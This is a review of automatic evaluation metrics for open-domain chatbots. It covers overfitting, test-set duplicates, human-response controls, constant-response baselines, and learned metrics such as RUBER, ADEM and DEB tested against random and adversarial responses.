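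Csaky and colleagues thought that the overfitted models' replies might actually be better, and cited informal observations from two earlier papers. Csaky's own *Deep Learning Based Chatbot Models* (2019) reports that models trained on film dialogue gave more varied and interesting replies after they had overfitted a little. *A Dual Encoder Sequence to Sequence Model for Open-Domain Dialogue Modeling* (2017) reports only that stopping at the lowest loss did not give better results.

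The 2019 paper also includes replies to three test contexts that the researchers had checked were not in the training data. At the loss minimum, the unfiltered model responded to advice on improving one's grades by saying it wanted to be a great singer. After overfitting, it responded with a thank-you, which is clearly better. Its reply about a job's starting salary was poor at both stages, and it asked about the kitchen both times when the topic was where to look for a home.

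Larger models provide stronger evidence that overfitting can help. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained language models on 2,000 short passages until they predicted those passages almost perfectly. For one version of Llama 3.1, perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on new text rose from 36 to 389. Yet people judged its long continuations at least as good as the human originals 42.9% of the time, up from 25.6%. When the researchers stopped the model from copying long runs of its training passages, the figure was still 41.2%.

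Greater confidence alone does not explain the improvement. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) made an ordinary model as confident as an overfitted one without changing its ranking of words, and it still repeated itself. The overfitted model repeated itself much less, and its top-ranked word differed from the ordinary model's in 43% of steps.

These results may not apply to the 2019 chatbots. Carlsson and colleagues started with models already trained on huge amounts of text, and the main fault they fixed was repetition in long passages. The 2019 transformer was trained from scratch and wrote replies of about ten words. Its replies may also have improved, but nobody had people compare the two stages.

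### Memorised sentences

An overfitted model might also score well because it repeats human sentences from its training data, whether or not they suit the conversation. Some replies in the 2019 appendix look like this. When someone could not come the next day because of a business trip, one overfitted model replied that cold, wet weather would make the roads slippery. Its reply to someone pointing out a bridge over the Thames was about a Spanish teacher and a Spanish museum.

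Random responses are such sentences, so they show how much of the rise this could explain. The overfitted model did move towards them on measures of wording. Its distinct-2 doubled, and its divergence from human word frequencies fell by almost 90%.

The overfitted model's BLEU-1 was almost four times that of random responses. Memorised sentences could raise BLEU that much only if the model used them in the right contexts.

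### The same conversations in training and testing

A model's test scores can keep rising after it has overfitted if the test conversations are also in its training data. Csaky and colleagues suspected something similar in 2019, and mentioned that many inputs might occur in both the training and test sets. A shared input is a problem only when the reply is identical too, since "thank you" can come up in any two conversations and get different answers.

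Wen, Luo and Mou (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Overlapping Problem of Open-Domain Dialogue Datasets*, measured how often this happens. They treated each utterance as a collection of words and calculated the overlap of two utterances *u* and *v* as

R(*u*, *v*) = 2|*u* ∩ *v*| / (|*u*| + |*v*|)

where |*u* ∩ *v*| is the number of words they share. For a context and its reply, they took the lower of the two overlaps, so a common greeting with a new reply would not count as a duplicate. In DailyDialog, 23.15% of the test pairs were identical to a training pair. In one version of OpenSubtitles, the figure was 34.49%.

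In one duplicated exchange, someone says, "Nice to see you, Patrick." The recorded reply is "Bob! I hear your team won the match." A model that Wen, Luo and Mou trained on DailyDialog produced this reply word for word and received a perfect BLEU score, although nothing in the context mentions Bob or a match.

The duplicates probably arose because the websites DailyDialog was collected from share teaching material. Other researchers counted duplicates of whole dialogues. Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models*, removed 228 of the 1,000 test dialogues as duplicates. Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026), in *Information-Matched Auditing of Conversational Emotion-Shift Forecasting*, found 134 exact copies. The second count is probably lower because small differences, such as an added speaker label, prevent an exact match.

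Wen, Zhang and Tan also found 101 exact copies among the validation dialogues, so duplicates could have raised the validation curves in the 2019 study as well. The validation loss could still rise despite these copies, because memorising a reply can lower its loss only to zero, while the loss on the other replies has no upper limit.

### How much of the rise copying can explain

Suppose that after 150 epochs the model gives the recorded reply to 23% of the test contexts, and that its other replies score the same on average as they did at the loss minimum. A copied reply scores 1 on BLEU and the embedding metrics. On coherence it scores the same as a human reply, 0.602 on average. The expected score is then

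0.23 × human score + 0.77 × score at the loss minimum

| Metric | At the loss minimum | Predicted from copying | Actual after 150 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-1 | 0.142 | 0.339 | 0.333 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.119 | 0.322 | 0.315 |
| Embedding average | 0.540 | 0.646 | 0.655 |
| Vector extrema | 0.497 | 0.613 | 0.607 |
| Greedy matching | 0.552 | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| Coherence | 0.538 | 0.553 | 0.567 |

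Copying alone could therefore produce nearly all of the rise on BLEU and the embedding metrics, even if the model's replies to new contexts had not improved. Copying explains only about half of the rise in coherence. Longer replies may account for some of the rest, since the average length grew from 8.6 words to 11.5, and copying alone would have raised it only to 9.9.

The calculation is rough. The 2019 study split DailyDialog differently from the official version that Wen, Luo and Mou measured, with 9,318 test pairs instead of 6,740, so its share of duplicates may not have been 23%. The model may also have memorised some of the duplicates before the loss reached its minimum. Still, several metrics rose by about the amount expected from copying, which would be an odd coincidence if copying contributed little to the rise.

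### What happened when researchers removed the duplicates

In the Gutenberg study, Csaky and Recski removed the overlapping pairs from the DailyDialog data used to train their transformers. They concluded that the overlap had partly caused the inflated 2019 results. Their new baseline scored 0.128 on BLEU-2, compared with 0.117 for random responses. It scored 0.519 on the embedding average, compared with 0.496, and 0.525 on coherence, compared with 0.493.

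The fall in BLEU-2 from 0.333 to 0.128 cannot be credited entirely to the missing duplicates, because the new baseline also stopped training at the loss minimum. The 2019 model scored only 0.135 at its own loss minimum, even with the duplicates in its training data. Separating the two effects would require a model trained for 150 epochs without duplicates, and neither study trained one.

Csaky and Recski suggested that further training would raise BLEU in the seven-language experiment, and they based this on the overfitted 2019 models. If those models owed their scores mainly to duplicates, the suggestion is doubtful. Csaky and Recski kept all dialogues from the same book together when they divided the Gutenberg data, which should leave fewer test replies for a model to memorise.

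Wen, Luo and Mou tested the effect of duplicates more directly, by scoring the same model with and without them in the test set. They used T5-small, a small language model already trained on other text, and removed test pairs with an overlap above 0.80. On DailyDialog, its BLEU-2 was about 34 out of 100 on the full test set and about 8 without the duplicates. The score also took longer to level off when the duplicates were included, and on OpenSubtitles it was still rising after 1,000 epochs.

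Published results are hard to compare when scores keep rising after overfitting, because each score depends on when the team stopped training. Two papers from 2021 report BLEU-2 scores of 9.8 and 32.6 on OpenSubtitles. Wen, Luo and Mou suggest that different stopping points may explain the gap. The test data may also have differed, because OpenSubtitles has no standard test set.

In *Stochastic Wasserstein Autoencoder for Probabilistic Sentence Generation*, Bahuleyan, Mou and colleagues (2018) discovered the overlap because a simple model scored too high. After 200 epochs on DailyDialog, its BLEU-4 was 6, compared with 0.009 and 2.84 in earlier papers. After they removed the duplicates from the test set, the four models in their final results scored between 0.59 and 0.98.

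Deleting duplicates from the test set makes it much smaller, so Wen, Luo and Mou removed them from all of DailyDialog and split it again. They then retrained two recent systems, AdaLabel and DialogBERT, whose developers had reported that the systems outperformed standard models on data with duplicates. The table gives BLEU-2 scores on the cleaned data with one turn of context.

| Model | BLEU-2 |
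| --- | --- |
| T5-small | 8.74 |
| GPT-2 | 7.67 |
| Transformer | 7.33 |
| AdaLabel | 6.72 |
| LSTM, an older type of network | 6.56 |
| DialogBERT | 5.42 |

Neither system beat the plain transformer. DialogBERT was at a disadvantage because it picked its words partly at random, while the others, including AdaLabel, always chose the most probable word. These scores have no random baseline, and they can't be compared with the random scores from 2019 because the smoothing differs.

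Some later studies use the cleaned data, including *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022). Duplicates are also common outside dialogue. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reports that 14.4% of the validation examples in RealNews, a collection of news articles, had a near copy in the training data.

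## A second human response scored as if it were a model's

The ground-truth response always gets a perfect score against itself, so researchers need a second human response to the same context to see how a person would score under the conditions a chatbot faces. They score this second response against references from other people. If people clearly prefer the human responses to a chatbot's, a valid metric should score them higher too, but in several published comparisons the chatbot scored higher.

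### The DSTC7 challenge

The seventh Dialog System Technology Challenge, or DSTC7, made this comparison in 2018. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (Yoshino, Hori and colleagues, 2019) describes a track in which teams built chatbots for Reddit discussions that began with a link to a web page. Each chatbot received the preceding turns and text from the linked page, and had to give an appropriate and informative response.

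The test set had 2,208 contexts, each with at least six human responses. For each context, the organisers set one response aside as the human entry and used five others as references. The scoring code in DSTC-MSR-NLP's *DSTC7*, the organisers' GitHub repository, can remove the human entry from the list of references and put another response in its place, so that it never compares the entry with itself.

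Seven teams submitted 26 systems. The organisers added a simple neural network, a random response from the training data, and a constant response: "I don't know what you mean."

The constant response ignores the conversation, yet it scored 2.87% on BLEU-4, above every submitted system (1.01% to 1.83%). Only the human responses scored higher, at 3.13%. METEOR, a word-overlap metric that also accepts synonyms and different forms of a word, placed the constant response above all but one of the teams' main entries. NIST, a variant of BLEU that gives rarer n-grams more weight, did better, with all three baselines scoring well below the top systems.

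The organisers also paid crowdworkers to rate responses to 1,000 of the contexts for relevance and interest, on scales from 1 to 5. Across both questions, the human responses averaged 3.55, the best system 2.93 and the constant response 2.46. The constant response did moderately well on relevance (2.60) but scored about the same as random responses on interest (2.32 against 2.35). The constant response's BLEU-4 score was 92% of the human score.

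### DialoGPT's scores above the human ones

A year later, a Microsoft team tested a stronger chatbot on the same contexts (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019, *DialoGPT*). They trained versions of GPT-2 on 147 million Reddit exchanges. The table compares their 345-million-parameter model with the human responses and with Team B, which won the challenge.

| Responses | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 | NIST-4 | METEOR | Average length |
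| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Team B | 14.35% | 1.83% | 2.52 | 8.07% | 15.1 |
| DialoGPT | 14.16% | 2.31% | 2.82 | 8.51% | 16.9 |
| DialoGPT with beam search | 19.18% | 6.05% | 2.97 | 9.29% | 14.2 |
| Human | 12.35% | 3.13% | 2.65 | 8.31% | 18.8 |

Beam search keeps several partial responses as the model generates a reply, which helps it find a response that is more probable as a whole. With beam search, DialoGPT scored higher than the human responses on all four metrics, and its BLEU-4 was nearly twice theirs. Team B also scored higher than the human responses on BLEU-2, although the crowdworkers had rated its responses 0.62 points lower.

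Zhang and colleagues did not conclude that their chatbot was more realistic than a person. They ran a further test on about 6,000 Reddit contexts. For 2,000 of these, they showed judges pairs of responses and asked which was more relevant. Besides beam search, they tried a version that generates 16 responses and picks the one from which a second model can best predict the context. This makes bland responses less likely to be chosen, because they could follow almost any context.

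| Responses | BLEU-4 | NIST-4 | METEOR | Judges' choice on relevance, against plain DialoGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beam search | 7.92% | 3.50 | 10.74% | 40% to 50% |
| Human | 7.48% | 4.25 | 10.64% | 47% to 45% |
| Plain DialoGPT | 4.56% | 3.06 | 9.81% | |
| Best of 16 | 3.94% | 3.33 | 11.23% | 52% to 40% |

BLEU-4 nearly reversed the judges' ranking. The beam-search version, which the judges rated worst, got the highest score, and the best-of-16 version, which they rated best, got the lowest. NIST ranked the human responses first, but it also ranked beam search above the best-of-16 version. The small difference between the human responses and plain DialoGPT on relevance was not statistically significant.

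*Coherence boosting* (2021) judges chatbots by how close they come to the human scores on the DSTC7 data, so a BLEU-4 of 6.05% would count against a chatbot. This is more sensible than rewarding the highest score, but it only works when several metrics are used together. On BLEU-4 alone, the constant response comes closer to the human score than either Team B or plain DialoGPT does. Its lack of variety would show on a metric such as distinct-2, where the human responses scored 67%.

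### How good the second human response is

When the judges compared the best-of-16 version directly with the human responses, they chose the chatbot's as more relevant 48% of the time and the human's 43%. Zhang and colleagues suspected that many Reddit comments were too erratic or depended on jokes the judges didn't know. One judge complained that "I was today years old when I realized this", a common internet joke, didn't sound human.

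A Reddit comment is therefore a weak positive control. A response written for the test may be a stronger one. For *USR*, Mehri and Eskenazi (2020) collected a new human response to each of 60 contexts from PersonaChat and 60 from Topical-Chat, a set of conversations in which the speakers draw on given facts. Six dialogue researchers rated the new responses along with the original ones and those of several models.

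| Responses | Topical-Chat, overall quality (1–5) | PersonaChat, overall quality (1–5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best model | 2.76 | 3.47 |
| Original human response | 4.25 | 4.36 |
| New human response | 4.80 | 4.80 |

Mehri and Eskenazi suggest that the people who wrote the new responses had the rating in mind, while the original speakers cared more about the conversation as a whole. The separate ratings support this. On PersonaChat, the new responses scored 0.96 out of 1 for using a fact or personal detail that came with the context, while the originals scored 0.56. The new and original responses scored almost the same for how well they continued the conversation, at 2.88 and 2.82 out of 3.

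The choice of human response therefore changes the human score by about half a point on a five-point scale. It wouldn't change the ranking here, because the original responses also score higher than the best model, by 0.9 points on PersonaChat and 1.5 on Topical-Chat. A metric that ranked any of these models above either kind of human response would be wrong about overall quality.

### Why a typical response can beat a specific one

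Zhang and colleagues attribute the high scores to the variety of good responses. A model learns to produce the most likely response, which should lie near the middle of all the responses people might give. A person gives just one of those responses, and it may be far from what the other five people said.

The effect is easy to calculate if we treat each response as a point in space. Suppose that human responses to a context scatter around a centre *m*, with an average squared distance of *V* from it. The references *r* and the second human response *h* are independent draws from this scatter. Then

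average of |*m* − *r*|² = *V*

average of |*h* − *r*|² = 2*V*

On average, a human response is farther from the references than a response at the centre is, even though the human response comes from the same source as the references. This is because the human response and the references both vary, while the centre is fixed.

A chatbot can't utter the average of several sentences, but it can choose words that turn up in many of them. Suppose someone asks, "What did you do on Saturday?", and there are three references:

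- i went to the beach with my sister
- i went to the new science museum
- i stayed home and cleaned the kitchen

The chatbot's response is "i went to the park with friends", and the second human response is "my brother taught me how to surf". Both have seven words. When there are several references, BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them. It bases the brevity penalty on the reference closest in length, so neither response is penalized for being short.

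Five of the chatbot's seven words ("i", "went", "to", "the" and "with") appear in the references, as do three of its six bigrams. Its BLEU-2 is the square root of 5/7 × 3/6, or 0.60. The human response shares only "my" and "to" with the references and has no matching bigram, so its BLEU-2 is 0 without smoothing. Both are good answers, but the human one describes an activity that none of the references mention.

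What a fourth reference would change depends on what it says:

| Fourth reference | Chatbot | Second human response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.60 | 0 |
| my cousin taught me how to surf | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| i went to the park | 0.76 | 0 |

More people go to the park than learn to surf from a relative, so a further reference is more likely to help the chatbot.

Searching more thoroughly for the most probable response, with beam search, raised BLEU-4 on the DSTC7 data from 2.31% to 6.05%, which fits this explanation. But the human responses were also longer, averaging 18.8 words against 14.2 for beam search, and this may have lowered their precision. On the larger Reddit test, where the averages were 13.1 and 11.3 words, the human responses came much closer on BLEU-4. Comparing only responses of similar length would help separate the two causes.

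### Captions, translations and one sentence for a whole test set

The same reversal happens outside dialogue. In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) used datasets with several human texts per item. They scored each human text against the item's other human texts, averaged the results, and scored a system's output against the same number of references. The table gives BLEU-4 scores out of 100.

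| Task | References per comparison | Human | System |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese news into English | 3 | 38.2 | 41.8 |
| English image captions | 4 | 19.5 | 30.3 |
| English video captions | 9 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| Chinese video captions | 9 | 17.3 | 25.3 |

None of these four tasks is dialogue. Translation and captioning leave less freedom than conversation does, so human texts should resemble each other more. Yet the systems scored higher than the human texts on BLEU in all four tasks, even where there were nine references. The human texts scored slightly higher on METEOR and on CIDEr, which gives less weight to common n-grams, for the translations and the English video captions.

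Caglayan and colleagues collected no ratings, so they had to assume that the human texts were at least as good as the systems' output. This is reasonable for translations but less certain for captions, which volunteers or crowdworkers may have written in a hurry. They advise against using such scores as evidence that a system has reached human level. That advice holds whether or not the assumption is right, because a metric that scores human texts far below its maximum can't show that a system writes as well as people do.

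They also replaced every "a" in a set of human image captions with a meaningless token, and BLEU fell from 19.95 to 9.20. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words does far more damage to the meaning, but BLEU fell only to 13.63. BERTScore ranked the two more sensibly, with a lower score when the content words were replaced.

This suggests that a system could easily get a high score by submitting the same sentence, made of common n-grams, for every input. Caglayan and colleagues searched each training set for the single sentence with the highest BLEU score on the whole test set. For a collection of short videos, it was "A man is playing", which scored 30.6, compared with 47.9 for the best published system.

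The best sentence for DailyDialog, the only dialogue dataset in this experiment, was "Where do you want to go?" Caglayan and colleagues scored this sentence against the five references per context that Gupta and colleagues had collected. The table compares its scores with those of HRED, a neural network that processes the conversation turn by turn.

| Metric | "Where do you want to go?" | HRED |
| --- | --- | --- |
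| BLEU-1 | 36.5 | 45.8 |
| BLEU-4 | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| METEOR | 10.9 | 11.1 |
| BERTScore | 0.225 | 0.289 |

The constant response scores almost as high as the trained model on METEOR, and about 80% as high on BLEU-1 and BERTScore. It had an unfair advantage, because the researchers chose it by looking at the test references. The DSTC7 organisers' response, "I don't know what you mean", beat every team on BLEU-4 without any such search.

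A constant response can outscore a chatbot without even being a sentence. The Topical-Chat paper evaluated its chatbot with F-1, which combines the share of the candidate's words found in the reference with the share of the reference's words found in the candidate. Mehri and Eskenazi joined the ten most frequent tokens in Topical-Chat, including a full stop, a comma, "i" and "the", and used the result as the response to every context. It scored 25.6, 3.6 points more than the chatbot.

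### Whether more references help

The obvious remedy for an unlucky reference is to collect more of them. Gupta and colleagues tested it on DailyDialog, where they had crowdworkers write four more responses to each test context. They scored a candidate *y* separately against each reference *r* and kept the best result:

score(*y*) = max d(*y*, *r*), taken over all the references *r*

where d is any metric that compares two texts. This is stricter than the usual BLEU with several references, because a candidate can't collect one phrase from each.

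In one example, a diner asks for the check and a chatbot replies, "sure, i'll grab it and be right with you." People gave this reply the top rating, but its BLEU-2 score was only 0.03 against the original reference, "ok, how was everything?" With the new references, which included "i'll be right back with it", the score rose to 0.33.

Gupta and colleagues then scored one of the newly written responses, as a second human response, alongside the responses of four models. For each metric, the table shows the average score of the second human response and that of the best model. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

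| Metric | Human, one reference | Best model, one reference | Human, several | Best model, several |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 0.164 | 0.106 |
| METEOR | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.146 | 0.112 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.168 | 0.209 | 0.350 | 0.304 |
| Vector extrema | 0.482 | 0.512 | 0.613 | 0.619 |
| Greedy matching | 0.680 | 0.717 | 0.756 | 0.765 |

With one reference, the human responses scored below three of the four models on every metric in the table. They scored clearly highest on the word-overlap metrics when there were several references. Gupta and colleagues conclude that human responses consistently rank first with several references, but in their own results a simple neural network still scored slightly higher than the humans on the two embedding metrics.

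With more references, the scores also agreed better with human ratings of 500 responses. The rank correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2 and from 0.19 to 0.28 for vector extrema. Most of the improvement came with the first three to five references, and it levelled off at around eight. Even the improved correlations are weak, so a score for a single response is still weak evidence of its quality.

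The human advantage may come partly from shared authorship. Each crowdworker wrote four responses to the same context, so the second human response probably had the same author as some of its references. The instructions asked for variety, but a person can easily reuse a phrase. Two of the four replies to the diner begin with "i'll" and contain "right" and "it". On BLEU-2, the human score more than tripled with the extra references, while no model's score doubled. A fairer test would take the candidate and the references from different people.

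In DSTC7, by contrast, extra references made BLEU worse at separating the submitted systems from a constant response. With a single reference, almost all the systems beat the constant response on BLEU, and the organisers chose that version for the challenge. They attributed the five-reference version's failure to BLEU's reliance on precision. If one of the five people wrote the constant response, "I don't know what you mean", it would get full marks for that context, whatever the other four wrote.

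The chance of such a match grows quickly with the number of references. If 4% of human responses are evasive in this way and responses are independent, a single reference is evasive in 4% of contexts, but at least one of five references is evasive in 18%. Extra references are less likely to include a match for a specific human response.

The two results are compatible because they concern different controls. Gupta and colleagues showed that extra references can make good human responses score higher than models' responses, but they did not test a constant response. Caglayan and colleagues tested one on the same data, and it nearly matched a trained model on METEOR. Extra references widen the range of responses that score well, which helps both specific and evasive responses.

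One way to limit this is to weight the references differently. In *deltaBLEU*, Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) searched 29 million Twitter exchanges for up to 15 that resembled each test exchange, and used their responses as additional references. Five crowdworkers rated how well each response fitted the new context, and the researchers converted the ratings to weights between −1 and 1. In one example, an exchange about some disappointed cousins, "they were very disappointed!!!" got 0.6 and "the weather in russia is very cool" got −0.7.

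In deltaBLEU, a matching n-gram earns the weight of the best-rated reference that contains it. The precision becomes

pₙ = Σ (highest weight × matches) / Σ (highest weight of any reference × occurrences)

where both sums run over the candidate's n-grams in all contexts. If the phrase "what you mean" occurs only in an evasive reference with a weight of 0.2, and the best reference for that context has a weight of 0.8, the match counts as a quarter. If it occurs only in references with negative weights, it lowers the score. But "i" and "the" still earn full credit whenever the best reference contains them, so a response made of common words keeps part of its advantage.

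Galley and colleagues compared seven systems, one of which gave random responses. They took groups of 100 responses and checked whether the difference between two systems' scores matched the difference in their human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations.

| References | BLEU-2 | deltaBLEU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original only | 0.260 | 0.280 |
| Those with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.343 | 0.405 |
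| All | 0.318 | 0.484 |

Adding the poorly rated references slightly lowered BLEU's correlation with human ratings, because BLEU treats them as equal to the good ones, and raised deltaBLEU's. These correlations can't be compared with those from DailyDialog, because averaging over 100 responses removes much of the noise. The study also didn't score a second human response, so it doesn't show whether deltaBLEU's weights would rank human responses above a chatbot's safe ones.

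The method needs new ratings for every test set, but not for every chatbot. Most of the references Galley and colleagues found had positive weights, and the negative ones improved the correlation only a little. They expected a larger effect if the crowdworkers had also rated random responses, which would have given the metric more examples of what a reply should not resemble.

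## Metrics trained to tell real responses from random ones

Researchers can also use random responses to train a metric. Recorded conversations supply real responses to many contexts, and a program can pair each context with a response from another conversation to create an example of a bad reply. These mismatched responses are called negatives, and the method is called negative sampling. It lets a metric learn from millions of examples without human ratings.

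### How RUBER works

Tao, Mou and colleagues (2017) used negative sampling to train one of the two parts of their metric, RUBER. This part compares the candidate with the context, which was a single turn in their data. The other part compares the candidate with the reference.

The context part is a neural network that reads both texts, turns each into a vector and outputs a score *s* between 0 and 1. In training, it scores the recorded response *r* and a random response *r*⁻ to the same context *c*. The training program then adjusts the network to reduce

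J = max(0, Δ − s(*c*, *r*) + s(*c*, *r*⁻))

This formula is a ranking loss, which is zero when the recorded response scores higher than the random one by at least the margin Δ. Suppose the margin is 0.5 and the recorded response scores 0.8. If the random response scores 0.6, the loss is 0.3, and training pushes the two scores apart. If it scores 0.1, the loss is zero, and the pair does not change the network.

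The reference part needs no such training. It resembles vector extrema, but keeps both the largest and the smallest value in each dimension of the word embeddings. It then takes the cosine similarity between the candidate's vector and the reference's. Tao and colleagues rescaled the scores from both parts to between 0 and 1 and tried several ways of combining them, including the mean and the maximum.

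They trained the network on 1.4 million exchanges from Douban, a Chinese forum. Nine volunteers then rated responses from a neural chatbot and from a retrieval system, which picks from a stock of human responses. The table gives the rank correlations with the volunteers' ratings.

| Metric | Retrieval system | Neural chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-2 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Reference part of RUBER | 0.32 | 0.32 |
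| Context part of RUBER | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Both parts, arithmetic mean | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Both parts, maximum | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The context part did better than the reference part, although it was trained without human ratings of response quality. Taking the maximum of the two scores was too lenient, because a candidate then needs to score well on only one part.

### Why passing the random-response test proves little

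RUBER's context part should score random responses low, because it is trained to do so. A good result on the random-response test shows that the training worked, but it is much weaker evidence that the metric can tell a good reply from a mediocre one on the same subject.

Many later metrics use a simpler training task, in which the network estimates the probability that a response is the real one. If half the training pairs are real and half are random, the best possible estimate is

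p(*r* | *c*) / (p(*r* | *c*) + p(*r*))

where p(*r* | *c*) is how often the response follows this context and p(*r*) is how often it occurs in the data overall. A response that is 100 times as common after this context as it is overall gets 100/101, or 0.99. If "I don't know" is as common after this question as anywhere else, it gets 0.5, even when it is a perfectly reasonable answer. So even an ideal classifier measures how strongly a response is linked to its context, which isn't quite the same as how good it is.

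Real networks also rely on shortcuts. Most random responses are about a different subject from the conversation, so a network can reject them by topic without checking whether they make sense as replies. Random responses are also ordinary human sentences, so a network can't learn from them to reject garbled ones.

### ADEM and its re-evaluation

ADEM, which Lowe, Noseworthy and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Towards an Automatic Turing Test*, learns from human ratings instead. The researchers collected ratings of 4,104 responses to 1,026 Twitter contexts. Each context had responses from three dialogue systems and a new one written by a person. ADEM's score is

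score = (**c**ᵀ*M***r̂** + **r**ᵀ*N***r̂** − α) / β

where **c**, **r** and **r̂** are vectors for the context, the reference and the candidate, and α and β bring the result into the range from 1 to 5. The first term measures the candidate's fit with the context and the second its fit with the reference. The vectors come from a network that had already learned to produce replies, so only the matrices *M* and *N* depend on the ratings. With vectors of 50 dimensions, these matrices contain 5,000 numbers, which ADEM had to learn from 2,872 rated responses.

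ADEM's rank correlation with the ratings was 0.43 on 616 other responses, compared with 0.05 for BLEU-2. In *Re-evaluating ADEM*, Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues (2019) tested the metric on Twitter conversations with responses that people had rated 4 or higher on average. They used it to score the recorded responses, altered versions of them, and some fixed replies.

| Candidate | Mean ADEM score | Share scoring above the recorded response |
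| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded response | 2.75 | |
| Without punctuation | 2.85 | 64% |
| Words in reverse order | 2.75 | 49% |
| Nouns only | 2.73 | 51% |
| Context repeated | 3.03 | Not given |
| "I'm sorry, can you repeat?" | 2.65 | Not given |
| "fantastic! how are you?" | 3.18 | 87% |

ADEM gave the recorded response an average score of only 2.75, even though that response was also the reference. The recorded response scored higher than the same words in reverse about half the time, and "fantastic! how are you?" scored higher than the recorded response in 87% of conversations. A chatbot could therefore get a better ADEM score by always giving this reply than by answering as a person did.

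The scores of the recorded responses had a standard deviation of only 0.34. Sai, Das Gupta and colleagues blame ADEM's formula, which multiplies the vectors together. For a given context and reference, the score is also a linear function of the candidate's vector. If a bad response's vector is halfway between those of two good ones, its score must be halfway between theirs, so ADEM can't give both good responses high scores and the bad one a low score.

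The training method probably explains part of the narrow range. ADEM is trained to minimise the squared difference between its scores and the ratings, which favours scores near the average when the evidence is weak. Well-calibrated predictions that correlate at 0.44 with the ratings, as ADEM's did, should have a standard deviation only 0.44 times that of the ratings. The narrow range would be harmless if ADEM ranked responses correctly, but the results for reversed words and the constant response show that it often doesn't.

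The researchers also searched 470,000 tweets for the response that ADEM scored highest for each context. ADEM gave these responses an average score of 3.93, but when people rated 250 of its top choices, the average was 1.9 out of 5. Searching for the highest score tends to find responses that the metric overrates, and training a chatbot to maximise that score carries the same risk.

### Irrelevant responses that share words with the context

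Sai and colleagues collected the five extra relevant responses per context for their dataset, DailyDialog++. For each of 11,429 contexts in the dataset, annotators also wrote five adversarial responses, which are irrelevant but designed to fool a metric. To write them, the annotators reused words from the context or chose closely related ones. Two other annotators checked each adversarial response and changed or removed any that might be acceptable.

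In one context, a speaker says that push-ups are a piece of cake and claims to do 30 a minute. A relevant response is "Start your timer, here we go." An adversarial response is "Would you like to eat a piece of cake before gym?"

Sai and colleagues first checked how well metrics separate relevant responses from random ones. Each reference-based metric in the table used the other four relevant responses as references. Accuracy is the share of responses the metric classified correctly, and guessing would give 50%. The correlation is between the metric's score and a label of 1 for relevant or 0 for random.

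| Metric | Accuracy | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BLEU-1 | 70.4% | 0.41 |
| BLEU-4 | 53.5% | 0.18 |
| Embedding average | 62.7% | 0.23 |
| Vector extrema | 63.9% | 0.33 |
| Greedy matching | 65.6% | 0.32 |
| ADEM | 64.7% | 0.40 |
| RUBER, context part | 78.2% | 0.64 |
| RUBER-Large, context part | 82.4% | 0.69 |
| DEB | 88.3% | 0.79 |

With a single reference, BLEU-1 fell to 61.3% and BLEU-4 to 51.2%, barely better than guessing. ADEM did little better than the embedding metrics, even though the researchers had trained it further for this task on relevant and random responses from this dataset, perhaps because its formula is too simple to learn the task well.

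DEB, the researchers' own metric, uses the language model BERT. They trained DEB on hundreds of millions of Reddit exchanges with an equal number of random pairings, and then on DailyDialog++ with random negatives. They ran the adversarial test only on the trained metrics, because BLEU and the embedding metrics don't use the context. The table shows the share of responses that each metric accepted as relevant.

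| Metric | Relevant accepted | Random accepted | Adversarial accepted | Accuracy, relevant against adversarial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RUBER | 78% | 21% | 48% | 65.0% |
| RUBER-Large | 82% | 17% | 44% | 68.9% |
| DEB | 88% | 11% | 54% | 66.8% |

DEB accepted the fewest random responses but the most adversarial ones. It led RUBER by ten percentage points on the random test but by less than two on the adversarial test, where RUBER-Large overtook it.

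The stages of DEB's training show the same thing. Training BERT on Reddit raised its accuracy from 72.7% to 84.2% on the random test, but only from 58.1% to 59.8% on the adversarial one. This stage used an enormous number of random negatives and mainly made the model better at rejecting them.

DEB also accepted 60% of relevant responses with their word order reversed. RUBER accepted 71%, not much less than the 78% it accepted in the normal order. One would expect this weakness in metrics whose negative training examples are all well-formed sentences.

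Sai and colleagues then had people rate replies from five chatbots to 100 contexts. DEB's scores had a rank correlation of 0.52 with these ratings, while RUBER's had 0.13. BERT-RUBER replaces the word vectors in RUBER's context part with BERT embeddings. It separated relevant from random responses with 75% accuracy, but its correlation with the ratings was 0.01.

Metrics may fail even to reject random responses in conversations unlike those they were trained on. Without further training, BERT-RUBER was 48.7% accurate on Twitter conversations, slightly worse than guessing. On conversations about films, RUBER's accuracy was 54.8% and DEB's was 62.7%.

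### Training on the adversarial responses

If random negatives are too easy, a metric can be trained on harder ones. The table shows accuracy on both tests after training with different negatives.

| Metric | Negatives in training | Random test | Adversarial test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RUBER-Large | Random | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| RUBER-Large | Adversarial | 64.0% | 90.5% |
| RUBER-Large | Both | 79.9% | 86.5% |
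| DEB | Random | 88.3% | 66.8% |
| DEB | Adversarial | 86.2% | 82.0% |
| DEB | Both | 88.7% | 92.7% |

DEB did well on both tests when trained on both kinds of negatives. Adding adversarial examples from just 100 contexts raised the share of adversarial responses it rejected from 46% to 71%.

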